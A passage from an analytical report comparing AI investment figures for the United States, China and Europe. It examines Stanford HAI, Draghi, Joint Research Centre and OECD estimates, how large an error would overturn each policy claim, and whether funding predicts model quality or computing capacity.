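| Waymo | 16 | 16 |
| Databricks | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 195 | 92.5 |

PitchBook counted $9.1 billion raised by all Chinese AI companies from 1 January to 12 April. The five American companies alone raised 21 times that amount by the announced figures and 10 times by the strict figures. The strict figures are too low for the full year, because Amazon has paid in full and SoftBank has made at least two of its three payments.

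By mid-2026, OpenAI had raised a total of $181.9 billion in venture capital and Anthropic $124.3 billion, according to the second-quarter edition of PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026). Stanford HAI's total for all Chinese AI companies from 2013 to 2025 is $131.8 billion.

Part of this fundraising will soon drop out of the private totals. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares on the Nasdaq at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion, which no measure of private investment would include. If OpenAI also lists, the American private total could fall sharply in a year when the country's leading AI companies raise more money than ever.

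## Europe's investment gap measured two ways

The giant American funding rounds of 2025 also widened the investment gap between the United States and Europe. Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in Europe at $20.9 billion that year, up only 7 per cent. The American total was 13.7 times as large, up from 5.6 times in 2024, judging by the growth rates. Without the world's 28 largest rounds, which raised an estimated $187 billion, it would have been about 5 times as large in 2025.

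"Europe" here includes the United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020. Without British companies, Europe raised $15.0 billion and the American lead is 19 to 1. If we use the OECD's much higher figure for Britain, the lead over Europe as a whole is 10 to 1.

Databases also disagree about how fast European funding is growing. *The startup paradox*, a presentation by the technology investor Prosus, uses data from the startup database Dealroom. It shows a European total of over $21 billion for 2025, almost the same as Stanford HAI's, but growth of 58 per cent instead of 7. Dealroom must therefore have counted about $13 billion for 2024, where Quid counted $19.5 billion.

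By Stanford HAI's count, Europe raised more private AI investment in 2025 than China's $12.4 billion, even without the United Kingdom, though European politicians often speak of falling behind China too. The two are about level, however, if Western databases miss nearly half of Chinese investment, as the rough estimate of $22 billion for China assumes.

### The shares in the Draghi report

In September 2023 the European Commission asked Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, to report on the EU's competitiveness. In the *Draghi report* (2024), he wrote that American companies receive 61 per cent of global funding for AI startups, Chinese companies 17 per cent and EU companies 6 per cent. The Commission's *The Draghi report on EU competitiveness* describes a "competitiveness compass", published in January 2025, that builds on Draghi's analysis.

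The numbers are easy to confirm, but their scope is less clear. ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, and heise's *Draghi competition report* apply the same figures only to the world's leading or main AI startups. If only leading companies count, a few huge funding rounds could determine the shares.

Draghi also gives no year for his figures. In the AI Index, the American and Chinese shares were 52 and 15 per cent for 2022, and 70 and 8 per cent for 2023, as first published. Draghi's figures match neither year, so they probably cover a longer period or come from another database. They are out of date too. By 2025, the AI Index put the United States at 83 per cent, China at less than 4 per cent, and Europe, including the United Kingdom, at 6 per cent.

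Draghi's shares imply an American lead over the EU of about 10 to 1. Euronews' *The AI race* (2026) says, in a passage on financing for European AI startups, that the United States invests "four to ten times more". Both figures reasonably describe startup funding in some recent year, but neither covers everything Europe spends on AI.

### Estimating spending from national accounts

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, developed a method that tries to include the AI spending that funding totals miss, such as what an insurer pays programmers to build a claims model.

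The Joint Research Centre's *Estimating investments in General Purpose Technologies* set out the method in 2020, noting that sources gave different figures for AI investment. The method treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that can change work in most industries, as electricity did. It therefore counts money that companies and governments spend on training staff or reorganising work around AI, as well as money spent on developing AI. Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues updated the method for 2023 in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (2025), an OECD working paper.

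The calculation has two steps. The researchers first collect economy-wide spending on ten items, such as software or the pay of computer specialists, mostly from official statistics. They then multiply each item by an estimate of the share that goes to AI:

*AI investment = the sum, over all items, of (total spending × AI share)*

For example, the OECD figures imply that companies and public bodies in France invested about €91 billion in software and databases in 2023. France had 0.207 AI patents for every patent in information and communications technology. Multiplying the investment by this ratio gives €18.9 billion of AI investment. The estimate did not involve checking whether any particular bank or ministry had bought AI software.

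The next table shows the AI shares in the two main estimates and where those shares come from. The shares are simple averages across EU countries, except for the Joint Research Centre's shares for equipment and for training, brands, design and organisation, which are worldwide.

| What the method counts | Source of the AI share | Joint Research Centre share | OECD share | EU total for 2023, €bn (OECD) |
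|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of computer specialists | AI graduates or university places, relative to all such specialists | 1.05% | 15.6% | 101.3 |
| Hardware, software and telecoms equipment | AI patents relative to computing and communications patents | 1.31% | 27.9% | 95.4 |
| Research and development | Average of AI's shares of patents and of scientific publications | 1.36% (patents) | 3.1% (patents), 14.0% (publications) | 33.4 |
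| Staff training, brands, design and organisation | AI patents relative to all patents | 0.2% | 3.1% | 26.6 |
| Pay of university teachers | AI degree programmes relative to all programmes | 2.7% | 0.4% | 0.3 |

The OECD puts total AI investment in the EU in 2023 at €257 billion, of which companies spent 73 per cent. That total is more than Stanford HAI's figure for corporate AI investment worldwide that year, $201 billion, which includes takeovers. *AI Watch*, the Joint Research Centre's report on 2020 (Evas, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022), put the EU total at only €12.7 billion to €16 billion.

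### Two to one or fourteen to one

Neither estimate compares total spending in the EU and the United States, because the researchers had no matching American data on the pay of AI specialists and university teachers. Evas and colleagues left both kinds of pay out of their comparison, and Fonteneau and colleagues compared only research, hardware, software and telecoms equipment.

| Measure | Year | United States | Europe | US ÷ Europe |
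|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, all Europe (AI Index) | 2024 | $109.9bn | $19.5bn | 5.6 |
| Private investment, all Europe (AI Index) | 2025 | $285.9bn | $20.9bn | 13.7 |
| Startup funding, EU (Draghi) | not given | 61% of world | 6% of world | 10 |
| Spending on comparable items, EU (Joint Research Centre) | 2020 | €21.2bn | €10.7bn | 2.0 |
| Spending on comparable items, EU (OECD) | 2023 | €313.9bn | €128.8bn | 2.4 |

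Comparing the American €313.9 billion with the EU's full €257 billion understates the gap, because the EU total includes more than €100 billion of pay for computer specialists and the American figure includes none.

The funding ratios are higher partly because startups make up much more of the American AI industry than of the European one. A Paris startup that raises €100 million adds the whole sum to the funding total at once, even if it keeps most of the money in the bank for two years. The same money enters the spending estimate only as the company hires people and buys equipment. If the company rents computing from an American cloud provider, much of the equipment its money pays for may count as American investment.

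The ratios also cover different years. The spending estimates stop at 2023, before annual capital expenditure by the largest American technology companies reached an estimated $425 billion. A 2025 estimate would almost certainly show an American lead wider than 2.4 to 1. That lead would probably still be narrower than the lead in funding, because ordinary companies' spending on staff and software is far more evenly spread.

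The Joint Research Centre's ratio also cannot show whether American companies were putting a larger part of their computing budgets into AI than European ones, because Evas and colleagues applied one worldwide AI share to hardware, software and telecoms equipment. That share cancels when we divide the American figure by the European one, so the ratio for these items, 2.1 to 1, is the ratio of all spending on them, AI-related or not. The same is true of staff training, brands, design and organisation. Together, all these items make up more than half of the EU figure in the comparison.

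Fonteneau and colleagues used a separate share for each country, which could in principle reveal such a difference. But patent counts also depend on what each country's law lets companies patent and how keen companies are to patent. Fonteneau and colleagues warn that European patent rules and habits are closer to one another than to American ones, so this problem matters most when comparing the two. For the EU to be level with the United States, the OECD's American shares would have to be about 2.4 times too high relative to the European ones.

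### How much depends on the AI shares

Very little of the rise in the EU total, from at most €16 billion in 2020 to €257 billion in 2023, can be real growth. The growth rates in the OECD paper imply that the EU already invested about €40 billion in AI-related hardware, software and telecoms equipment in 2019, whereas Evas and colleagues found €4.6 billion for the same items in 2020.

We can test how much of the difference comes from the assumed shares. Dividing each country's 2023 result by its AI share shows that the EU spent a total of about €440 billion on hardware, software and telecoms equipment. At the Joint Research Centre's share of 1.31 per cent, the AI part would be about €6 billion instead of €95 billion. Applying the same share to computer specialists' pay cuts that item from €101 billion to about €7 billion. These two changes alone reduce the EU total from €257 billion to about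 €73 billion.

The OECD range of €220 billion to €294 billion doesn't cover the possibility that all the shares were too high. Fonteneau and colleagues got the range by raising and lowering each share according to how much it varied between countries. They also tried an alternative set of shares, which lowered the total by only 6 per cent, and concluded that the main result was meaningful. But the alternative shares were mostly averages of the original ones, so this test didn't cover that possibility either.

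Some of the shares are plainly wrong for individual countries:

- Lithuania's share for equipment and software is 133 per cent, because the OECD identifies AI patents and computing patents by separate rules and Lithuania had more of the former. The method therefore finds about €2.8 billion of AI investment in about €2.1 billion of total spending.
- Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no AI patents in the data, so the method finds no AI spending on software or equipment there at all.
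- Romania's share for computer specialists is 57 per cent. Taken literally, more than half of its university-educated computer specialists work on AI.

The Romanian figure shows a wider problem with the largest item in the total. Fonteneau and colleagues had no count of AI specialists, so they used the number of university places on courses with some AI content. A student who takes one machine learning module adds to the AI share, even if they go on to maintain a company's email system. The publication share is also generous, since it counts about one in seven scientific publications in the average EU country as AI research.

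The method may also count some work twice. Statisticians often value the software a company writes for its own use by taking a percentage of its computer specialists' pay. The OECD total includes both that software and the pay. Fonteneau and colleagues defend counting all of the pay by arguing that AI is young and changes quickly, but that doesn't remove the overlap.

Many of the inputs are old. The patent shares and the figures for teachers' pay are from 2021, and those for university places are from the 2020–21 academic year. The data on brands, design and organisation also end in 2021, and the researchers projected them forward to 2023. So the AI shares in the 2023 estimate mostly date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the OECD series, AI investment in equipment and software fell in 2023, largely because AI's share of patents declined.

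### The case for the method

Defenders of the method can reply that a rough estimate of all AI spending is better than an exact count of a small part of it. Evas and colleagues warn that their results are not directly comparable with figures for venture capital or for the research budgets of large digital companies, because those cover only one aspect of AI investment. Fonteneau and colleagues describe their figures as broad estimates and attribute the high totals to their wider definition of AI.

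Funding rounds leave out a great deal of AI investment, but how much depends on the share of broader spending attributed to AI. The Joint Research Centre estimates that the EU spent at most €16 billion on AI in 2020, which is similar to recent startup funding in Europe. The OECD's estimate of AI spending is more than ten times that funding.

In March 2025 the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted new rules for national accounts that list AI as an asset for the first time. Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates under those rules by 2029 or 2030. Until then, nobody can check the AI shares against what companies spend.

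### The EU's €20 billion target

The Commission announced its AI investment target in 2018, before it had a method for tracking that investment. The target was €20 billion of public and private money in total from 2018 to 2020, and then €20 billion a year over the following decade. Work on the Joint Research Centre's method began in 2019.

The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) found no documented assessment to justify the Commission's €20 billion target or to show how much should come from public and private sources. The Commission had also not specified how to measure progress. It had consulted national governments on the plan but had not collected data on the state of AI in each country.

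Tracking was also poor. The Joint Research Centre's mandate covered data only for 2019 to 2021, so the Commission had no comparable figures for 2022 or 2023. The Commission also did not set up a system to show what each country would contribute. Of the 20 national authorities that answered the auditors' survey, only nine had set multi-year targets for public spending on AI.

The Joint Research Centre's higher estimates put EU investment at about €37 billion from 2018 to 2020, well above the €20 billion target. The auditors still criticised the target for lacking ambition, because the gap with the United States had more than doubled over the same period. On comparable items, the gap grew from €4.3 billion to €10.5 billion, but the ratio of American to European investment rose only from 1.9 to 1 in 2018 to 2.0 to 1 in 2020. Investment more than doubled on both sides, so the gap in euros would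 have widened even if EU investment had grown at the same rate as American investment.

The estimates also changed between editions. The Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* report on 2019 put EU investment that year at €7.9 billion to €9 billion. The next edition raised the upper figure to €12.5 billion after changing how it estimated research spending. In March 2022, the centre's *AI Watch Index* (2022) reported that the EU was on track to exceed €20 billion a year, assuming the 39 per cent growth of 2019 would continue. Evas and colleagues later put growth in 2020 at 20 to 28 per cent.

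The Commission's spending from the EU budget was easier to check, because patents weren't needed to estimate how much of it went to AI. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* reports that the Commission nearly met its €1.5 billion target for 2018 to 2020 but fell €600 million short of a €2 billion target for 2021 and 2022, because its main research programme started late.

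The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed in its *Council Conclusions* (2024) on the audit that publicly funded AI projects need measurable targets and indicators, but added that these should not create extra work for the people running the projects.

Whether the EU has reached its target of €20 billion a year in AI investment still depends on the method. The Joint Research Centre's last estimate, for 2020, was between 64 and 80 per cent of the target. The OECD's estimate, for 2023, was nearly 13 times the target. Most of the difference comes from the share of spending assumed to go to AI.

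## What policy arguments have drawn from the figures

The EU used investment totals to set itself a target. Most other policy arguments use them to compare countries, and they make five kinds of claims. The first four are about which country is ahead (rank), how far ahead it is (ratio), whether a gap is growing or shrinking (trend), and whether a sum is large or small for some purpose (level). The fifth kind, predictions, treat investment as a sign of which country will have the better AI.

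The break-even error of a claim is how wrong a figure would have to be for the claim to fail. Suppose country A reportedly raised $60 billion and country B $20 billion. If A's figure is correct, the claim that A raised more holds unless B's true total is at least $60 billion, three times the reported figure. The claim that A raised at least two and a half times as much as B fails once B's true total passes $24 billion, only a fifth above the reported figure.

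### Who is ahead

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, under former Google head Eric Schmidt, to advise on AI and defence. Its *Interim Report* (2019) listed more than 2,000 AI startups among America's advantages, "twice that of our nearest competitor". This compares the number of companies, not investment, and a twofold error in the ratio would erase the lead. Tsinghua University's 2018 count of 1,011 Chinese AI companies fits the claim, but the Beijing city commission's count of 4,040 from the same period would put China ahead by two to one.

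The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) makes a similar claim about money. It compares $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024 with "just $9 billion" for "second-place China". China's figure would have to be about 12 times too low to reverse that order, and 23 times too low to reverse it in 2025. The widest disagreement over a Chinese total, between Tsinghua and ABI Research for 2017, is a factor of less than six, so the United States would still lead if China's figures were too low by that much.

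CB Insights' ranking for 2017 had a smaller margin. China would have lost its lead if a fifth of its total should not have been counted, and ByteDance's round, which CB Insights probably included, was equal to more than a quarter of that total.

CSET's advice in 2020, "Don't panic about China", also rested mainly on a ranking. Arnold's Brookings article argued that misreading China's position could lead to "rushed or overbroad policies". On disclosed amounts for 2019, the ranking would have been wrong only if China's figure was 4.6 times too low. That is only a little more than the gap between the Tsinghua and CB Insights figures, which differ by a factor of almost four. The advice was therefore sound, but it had much less room for error than the same claim has today.

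The Council of Economic Advisers also concludes that China ranks second and the EU third on most measures of AI. For private investment, that order depends on which years are counted. The Council puts the total for all EU countries from 2013 to 2024 at roughly $50 billion, less than half of the AI Index's $119 billion for China. In 2025 alone, Europe without the United Kingdom was slightly ahead of China, but China would be ahead if its figure were about a fifth too low.

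### How far ahead

The break-even error for a ratio depends on how exact the claim is. The web summary of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes the United States as "committing 23 times more than China". The table tests that claim and some looser ones against the American total of $285.9 billion.

| Claim about 2025 | Fails if China's true total is above | Times the recorded $12.4bn |
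|---|---|---|
| 23 to 1, to the nearest whole number | $12.7bn | 1.02 |
| At least 20 to 1 | $14.3bn | 1.15 |
| At least 10 to 1 | $28.6bn | 2.3 |
| At least 5 to 1 | $57.2bn | 4.6 |
| The United States is ahead | $285.9bn | 23 |

Comparing Chinese and Western counts for early 2026 suggests that the true Chinese total might be 1.8 times the recorded one. The OECD's cumulative figure for China is 2.3 times the AI Index's, and Tsinghua's figure for 2017 was 3.8 times CB Insights'. An undercount as large as any of these would refute the claim of a lead of at least 20 to 1, but a claim of at least 5 to 1 would hold under all three. Correcting by the OECD's factor gives a lead of almost exactly 10 to 1, which is the popular claim. Western trackers differ much less over China in 2025, but they could all be missing the same funding rounds.

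The Council of Economic Advisers also cites an estimate of $56 billion for Chinese public spending on AI in 2025. Adding all of it to China's private total gives about $68 billion and cuts the American lead to roughly 4 to 1, even with American public spending included at its 2024 level. Some of the $56 billion may already be in the private total, because state funds take part in private funding rounds. Because this ratio covers both public and private spending, it is more useful than the 23 to 1 ratio for comparing how much each country spends on AI.

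The Council's paper contains a second American figure for 2024, $94 billion, from Our World in Data. It covers the same rounds as the first figure and differs only because Our World in Data adjusts for inflation. The Council then describes worldwide corporate investment of $252 billion as concentrated in the United States and gives the $94 billion as evidence. That is only 37 per cent of the total, which would be weak evidence of concentration, but the two figures are not comparable because the corporate total includes takeovers and the American figure does not. The American share of private investment alone was about 72 per cent, so the mistake weakened the Council's own case.

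### Whether the gap is closing

A database that misses 40 per cent of Chinese investment every year still shows the right trend. Claims about the trend are wrong only if the missing share changes over time.

ITIF (2024), a technology think tank in Washington, wrote that China's financial landscape underscored its "rapid catch-up", while conceding that the United States "dwarfs" it in private AI investment. As evidence, it cited foreign money that had begun to reach Chinese generative AI companies. But the 2024 AI Index implies that the American lead grew from about 4 to 1 in 2022 to 8.7 to 1 in 2023. The gap could have actually narrowed only if Quid's coverage of Chinese investment had fallen by more than half in a single year.

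The claim is easier to defend if the car makers are left out of China's 2022 total, because coverage would then need to have fallen by only about a third. The next edition raised China's 2023 figure by 22 per cent, but it also raised the American figure, and the American lead stayed above 7 to 1. ITIF's statement that Chinese language models were closing the performance gap was better supported, as that gap continued to narrow while the funding gap grew.

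Arguments can also cite a trend after newer data has stopped supporting it. TechNode's *US should extend export ban, bump AI spending* (2019), a news item on Schmidt's commission, noted that China "briefly surpassed" the United States in AI venture capital in 2017. By the time it was published, CB Insights and ABI Research had both put the United States back in front. The item also reported that Chinese spending on AI research grew by 300 per cent from 1991 to 2015, but the commissioners' own figure was a thirtyfold rise in all Chinese research and development over those years.

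CSET's 2020 article also argued that AI was "a global wave, not a bipolar contest", based on growth rates such as Japan's, where disclosed investment rose more than elevenfold between 2015 and 2019. Japan started from only about $45 million, so one or two large rounds could produce most of that growth. According to CB Insights, companies outside the United States raised 36 per cent of the world's AI funding in 2019 and about 15 per cent in 2025, although the amount they raised more than tripled, from about $10 billion to $34 billion. Funding did grow globally, but it grew much faster in the United States, the opposite of what extending the 2019 trend would have suggested.

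### Whether a sum is large or small

In the policy chapter of the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI calls American public investment in AI "modest compared to private-sector spending". It compares $20.4 billion of federal grants and contracts from 2013 to 2024 with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. Because the public figure covers twelve years and the private figure only one, the comparison makes the gap look smaller than it is.

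| Period | Private, $bn | Public, $bn | Private ÷ public |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Stanford HAI compares them | 285.9 (2025) | 20.4 (2013–24) | 14 |
| 2013 to 2024 for both | 471.4 | 20.4 | 23 |
| 2024 for both | about 110 | 5.9 | 19 |

The public spending figure would have to be around 20 times too low to reverse the claim. It comes from public procurement records, which omit classified contracts, and excludes government researchers' pay. Those gaps could be large, but a twentyfold error is hard to imagine.

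Comparing American and European public commitments to AI, using figures from the same chapter, is much less reliable. Stanford HAI's American total of $20.4 billion is more than five times its European total of $3.7 billion for the same years, but the American total includes $15.9 billion in grants. The European total covers only contracts, because data on grants are not available in the same form. American contracts alone come to $3.9 billion, almost the same as Europe's. Even the contract figures are not fully comparable, since some European entries record the maximum value of a contract and not what the government spent. Stanford HAI keeps the two sets of results apart for these reasons.

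Neither comparison shows how much a government should spend. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, urged Congress to double federal funding for non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That schedule implies $8 billion for 2024. The AI Index puts federal funding that year at $5.9 billion, with defence included. The commissioners used federal spending on biomedical research as their benchmark. They argued that companies were concentrating on machine learning and commercial goals, leaving other kinds of research underfunded. Errors in the private totals don't affect that argument, and a larger private total could even strengthen it.

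Some level claims concern cross-border investment. According to Fox Business' *US VC firms investing billions in Chinese AI, military and tech firms*, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) found that five American venture capital firms had put more than $1.9 billion into Chinese AI companies that it linked to China's military or to human rights abuses. The lawmakers believed they had missed billions more. Finding more deals would only raise the total, so their claim is safe as a minimum. But $1.9 billion is less than 2 per cent of the $110 billion that the AI Index records for Chinese AI companies from 2013 to 2023, and it would have to be nearly six times as large to reach a tenth.

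Whether to restrict such investment depends less on the amount than on what comes with it. Arnold (2021) said in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, which advises Congress on China, that American capital was not a limiting factor for Chinese technology companies, which depended more on foreign expertise. Luong, a CSET analyst, explained in 2024 testimony of the same title how capital and expertise can arrive together. When Intel's investment arm backed Easy Tech, a Chinese AI chip company, the company's profile rose and a state-backed fund in Zhuhai also invested. Investment totals would include Intel's money but not its effect.

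CSET's *From China to San Francisco* describes a proposal from Schmidt's commission to make investors from China and Russia notify the government of every investment in an American AI company. The commissioners considered this necessary to counter "adversarial capital". In CSET's data, Chinese investors took part in only 2 per cent of investments in American AI companies in 2019. The true share could be higher, because some investors stay hidden or work through foreign subsidiaries, but even five times the recorded share would be only 10 per cent. The low share does not refute the commissioners, because a single stake in a company with sensitive technology would be enough to justify their worry.

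### From money to better AI

Some sources also use investment figures to predict who will lead in AI. CIW's article for investors lists American capital among the indicators that "predict long-term leadership". *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), from the security company Recorded Future, forecasts that China is unlikely to "sustainably surpass" the United States by 2030, based on venture funding, talent, computing capacity and other factors. The Council of Economic Advisers finds it "unsurprising", given the investment, that the United States had built 154 of the world's 331 large AI systems.

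A prediction based on investment figures can be wrong even if every figure is exact, because it also depends on money turning into capability at a similar rate in both countries. Data from recent years do not support that assumption. ITIF gives the number of notable models (a selection of the most significant ones) for 2023, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives it for 2025.

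| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, US ÷ China | about 8 | 23 |
| Notable models, United States | 61 | 50 |
| Notable models, China | 15 | 30 |
| Notable models, US ÷ China | 4.1 | 1.7 |

The funding ratio nearly tripled while the ratio of models fell by more than half. The best models are also close in quality. In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 on the Arena leaderboard, and the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The Next Web contrasts this 2.7 per cent gap with China "spending 23 times less". At least four explanations fit these numbers, and more than one can be true.

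*Private investment figures leave out companies' own money.* Anthropic and ByteDance, whose models top that leaderboard, fund their work differently. Anthropic pays for its models largely with money from investors, $32.5 billion of it in 2025 by CB Insights' count, and all of that belongs in the American total. ByteDance can pay for its models out of its income from apps such as TikTok, so China's private total for 2025 probably includes little or nothing for ByteDance's model. The same was true of DeepSeek until June 2026. Capital expenditure, which does include companies' own money, gives an American lead of about 7.5 to 1.

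Chinese policy also deliberately mixes public and private money. Luong quotes the government's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, which calls for using public investment to "stimulate private investment activity".

*The leaderboard compresses differences.* Visitors to Arena see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The scores come from those votes, on a scale similar to chess ratings, where the expected share of votes for the stronger model is

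*1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

and *d* is the difference in points. A difference of 39 points means that users preferred the American model about 56 per cent of the time. If they had preferred it three times out of four, the difference would be 191 points, and the "gap" would still be only 13 per cent.

The 2.7 per cent gap has no meaning in itself, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing a single vote. The Next Web compares the 2.7 per cent with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those are differences in scores on several benchmarks, so the comparison cannot show how fast China caught up. Benchmarks also compress differences once the best models approach full marks. Votes on everyday questions may be a poor measure of ability at hard work such as long programming tasks. Still,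 56 per cent of votes is a narrow lead, and it would be surprising if a 23-fold difference in ability did not show up on the leaderboard.

It takes time to turn investment into computers and then use them to produce models. Stanford HAI estimates that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025 and Anthropic $6.8 billion. By CB Insights' figures, the two companies raised $73.5 billion that year, more than three times their combined computing spending. Much of the 2025 money therefore cannot have influenced a leaderboard in March 2026, and the funding ratio of about 12 to 1 for 2024, or 8 to 1 for 2023, is a fairer comparison.

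The American lead in funding was already growing in 2023 and 2024, so if funding took a year or two to affect models, the gap between them should have widened by 2026. Instead, it narrowed. For this explanation to hold, the delay would have to be longer, or the effect would have to come all at once from the very large sums of 2025 and 2026.

*Chinese developers get more from each dollar.* DeepSeek is the usual example. One reason could be that following is cheaper than leading, since a developer can learn from published research or train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* concludes that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made innovations of their own.

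Falling costs may also help developers that are behind. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the price of using AI models has been falling at least ninefold a year, possibly because of more efficient software and better hardware. A developer that reaches a given standard a year late may therefore pay much less to do so. But these prices are for running models, not training them, so they support this conclusion only indirectly.

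A rough calculation shows that the 23-to-1 investment ratio is a poor measure of the technical gap. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the computing used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. If Chinese developers trained their models with one twenty-third as much computing, and nothing else mattered, they would be about 2.3 years behind. The Council also cites a Microsoft estimate that only seven countries, including China, have a model in the world's top 200, and that the last of the seven is 11 months behind the American frontier. By that estimate, China is at most 11 months behind, which at fourfold annual growth corresponds to a 3.6-fold difference in computing.

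A country can also build one good model without a huge amount of private investment. The Council estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million, not counting researchers, failed experiments and serving users. China's recorded private investment for 2025 would have paid for 25 such training runs. The American total supports several rival developers and nearly 2,000 newly funded companies, most of which do not compete on the leaderboard.

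ByteDance's own spending and the arbitrary scale are facts, but the delay and the efficiency of Chinese laboratories are still conjecture. Nobody can tell how much of the apparent efficiency is real until someone corrects for the missing money.

### Computing capacity as an alternative

Computing capacity avoids some of these problems because it includes data centres however they are funded, whether ByteDance or Google builds them from its own income or a city government finances them. This makes it a better guide than private investment to which country can train large models or run them for many users, especially when companies cannot buy chips freely. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the Council of Economic Advisers reports that almost all Chinese models were trained on American hardware.

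Luong expected the controls to make Chinese companies rely, at least in the short term, on less advanced chips made in China, which are not ideal for training large language models. An investment total would not show this, because a dollar spent on a weak chip adds as much to the total as a dollar spent on a good one.

National estimates of computing capacity have a worse coverage problem than funding databases. The Council of Economic Advisers credits heavy investment for the American share of the world's AI computing capacity, which it puts at about 74 per cent in May 2025. That figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. If the recorded clusters are typical, the United States has at least 2.8 times as much capacity as China, even counting all capacity outside the United States as Chinese.

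Suppose the dataset covers 15 per cent of world capacity but its clusters are not typical of the rest. The recorded American clusters are then 11 per cent of the world total, and the United States would have less than half of the total only if under 46 per cent of the unrecorded capacity were American. That is far below the 74 per cent American share in the dataset, but Chinese clusters may well be missing more often, because a developer that expects export controls has good reason not to disclose its clusters.

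Ranking countries by their number of AI supercomputers instead of their computing capacity can reverse the order. In the AI Index, Stanford HAI counts 85 state-backed AI supercomputers in China by 2025 and 41 in North America. But private companies own most of the large-scale capacity, and the count gives a small university machine the same weight as a vast one. The country where the chips are located is also not always the country that uses them. American companies are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a Chinese company can rent computers abroad.

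*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that China could lead in AI by using it more widely. Chinese developers release models that anyone can download, which makes it cheap to put AI into factories, logistics and robots. The data from that use may bring advantages that American companies cannot easily copy, even if their models stay ahead on benchmarks. Figures on investment or chips would not settle this argument. The relevant figures would measure use, such as the 295,000 industrial robots that China installed in 2024, nearly nine times the American number.
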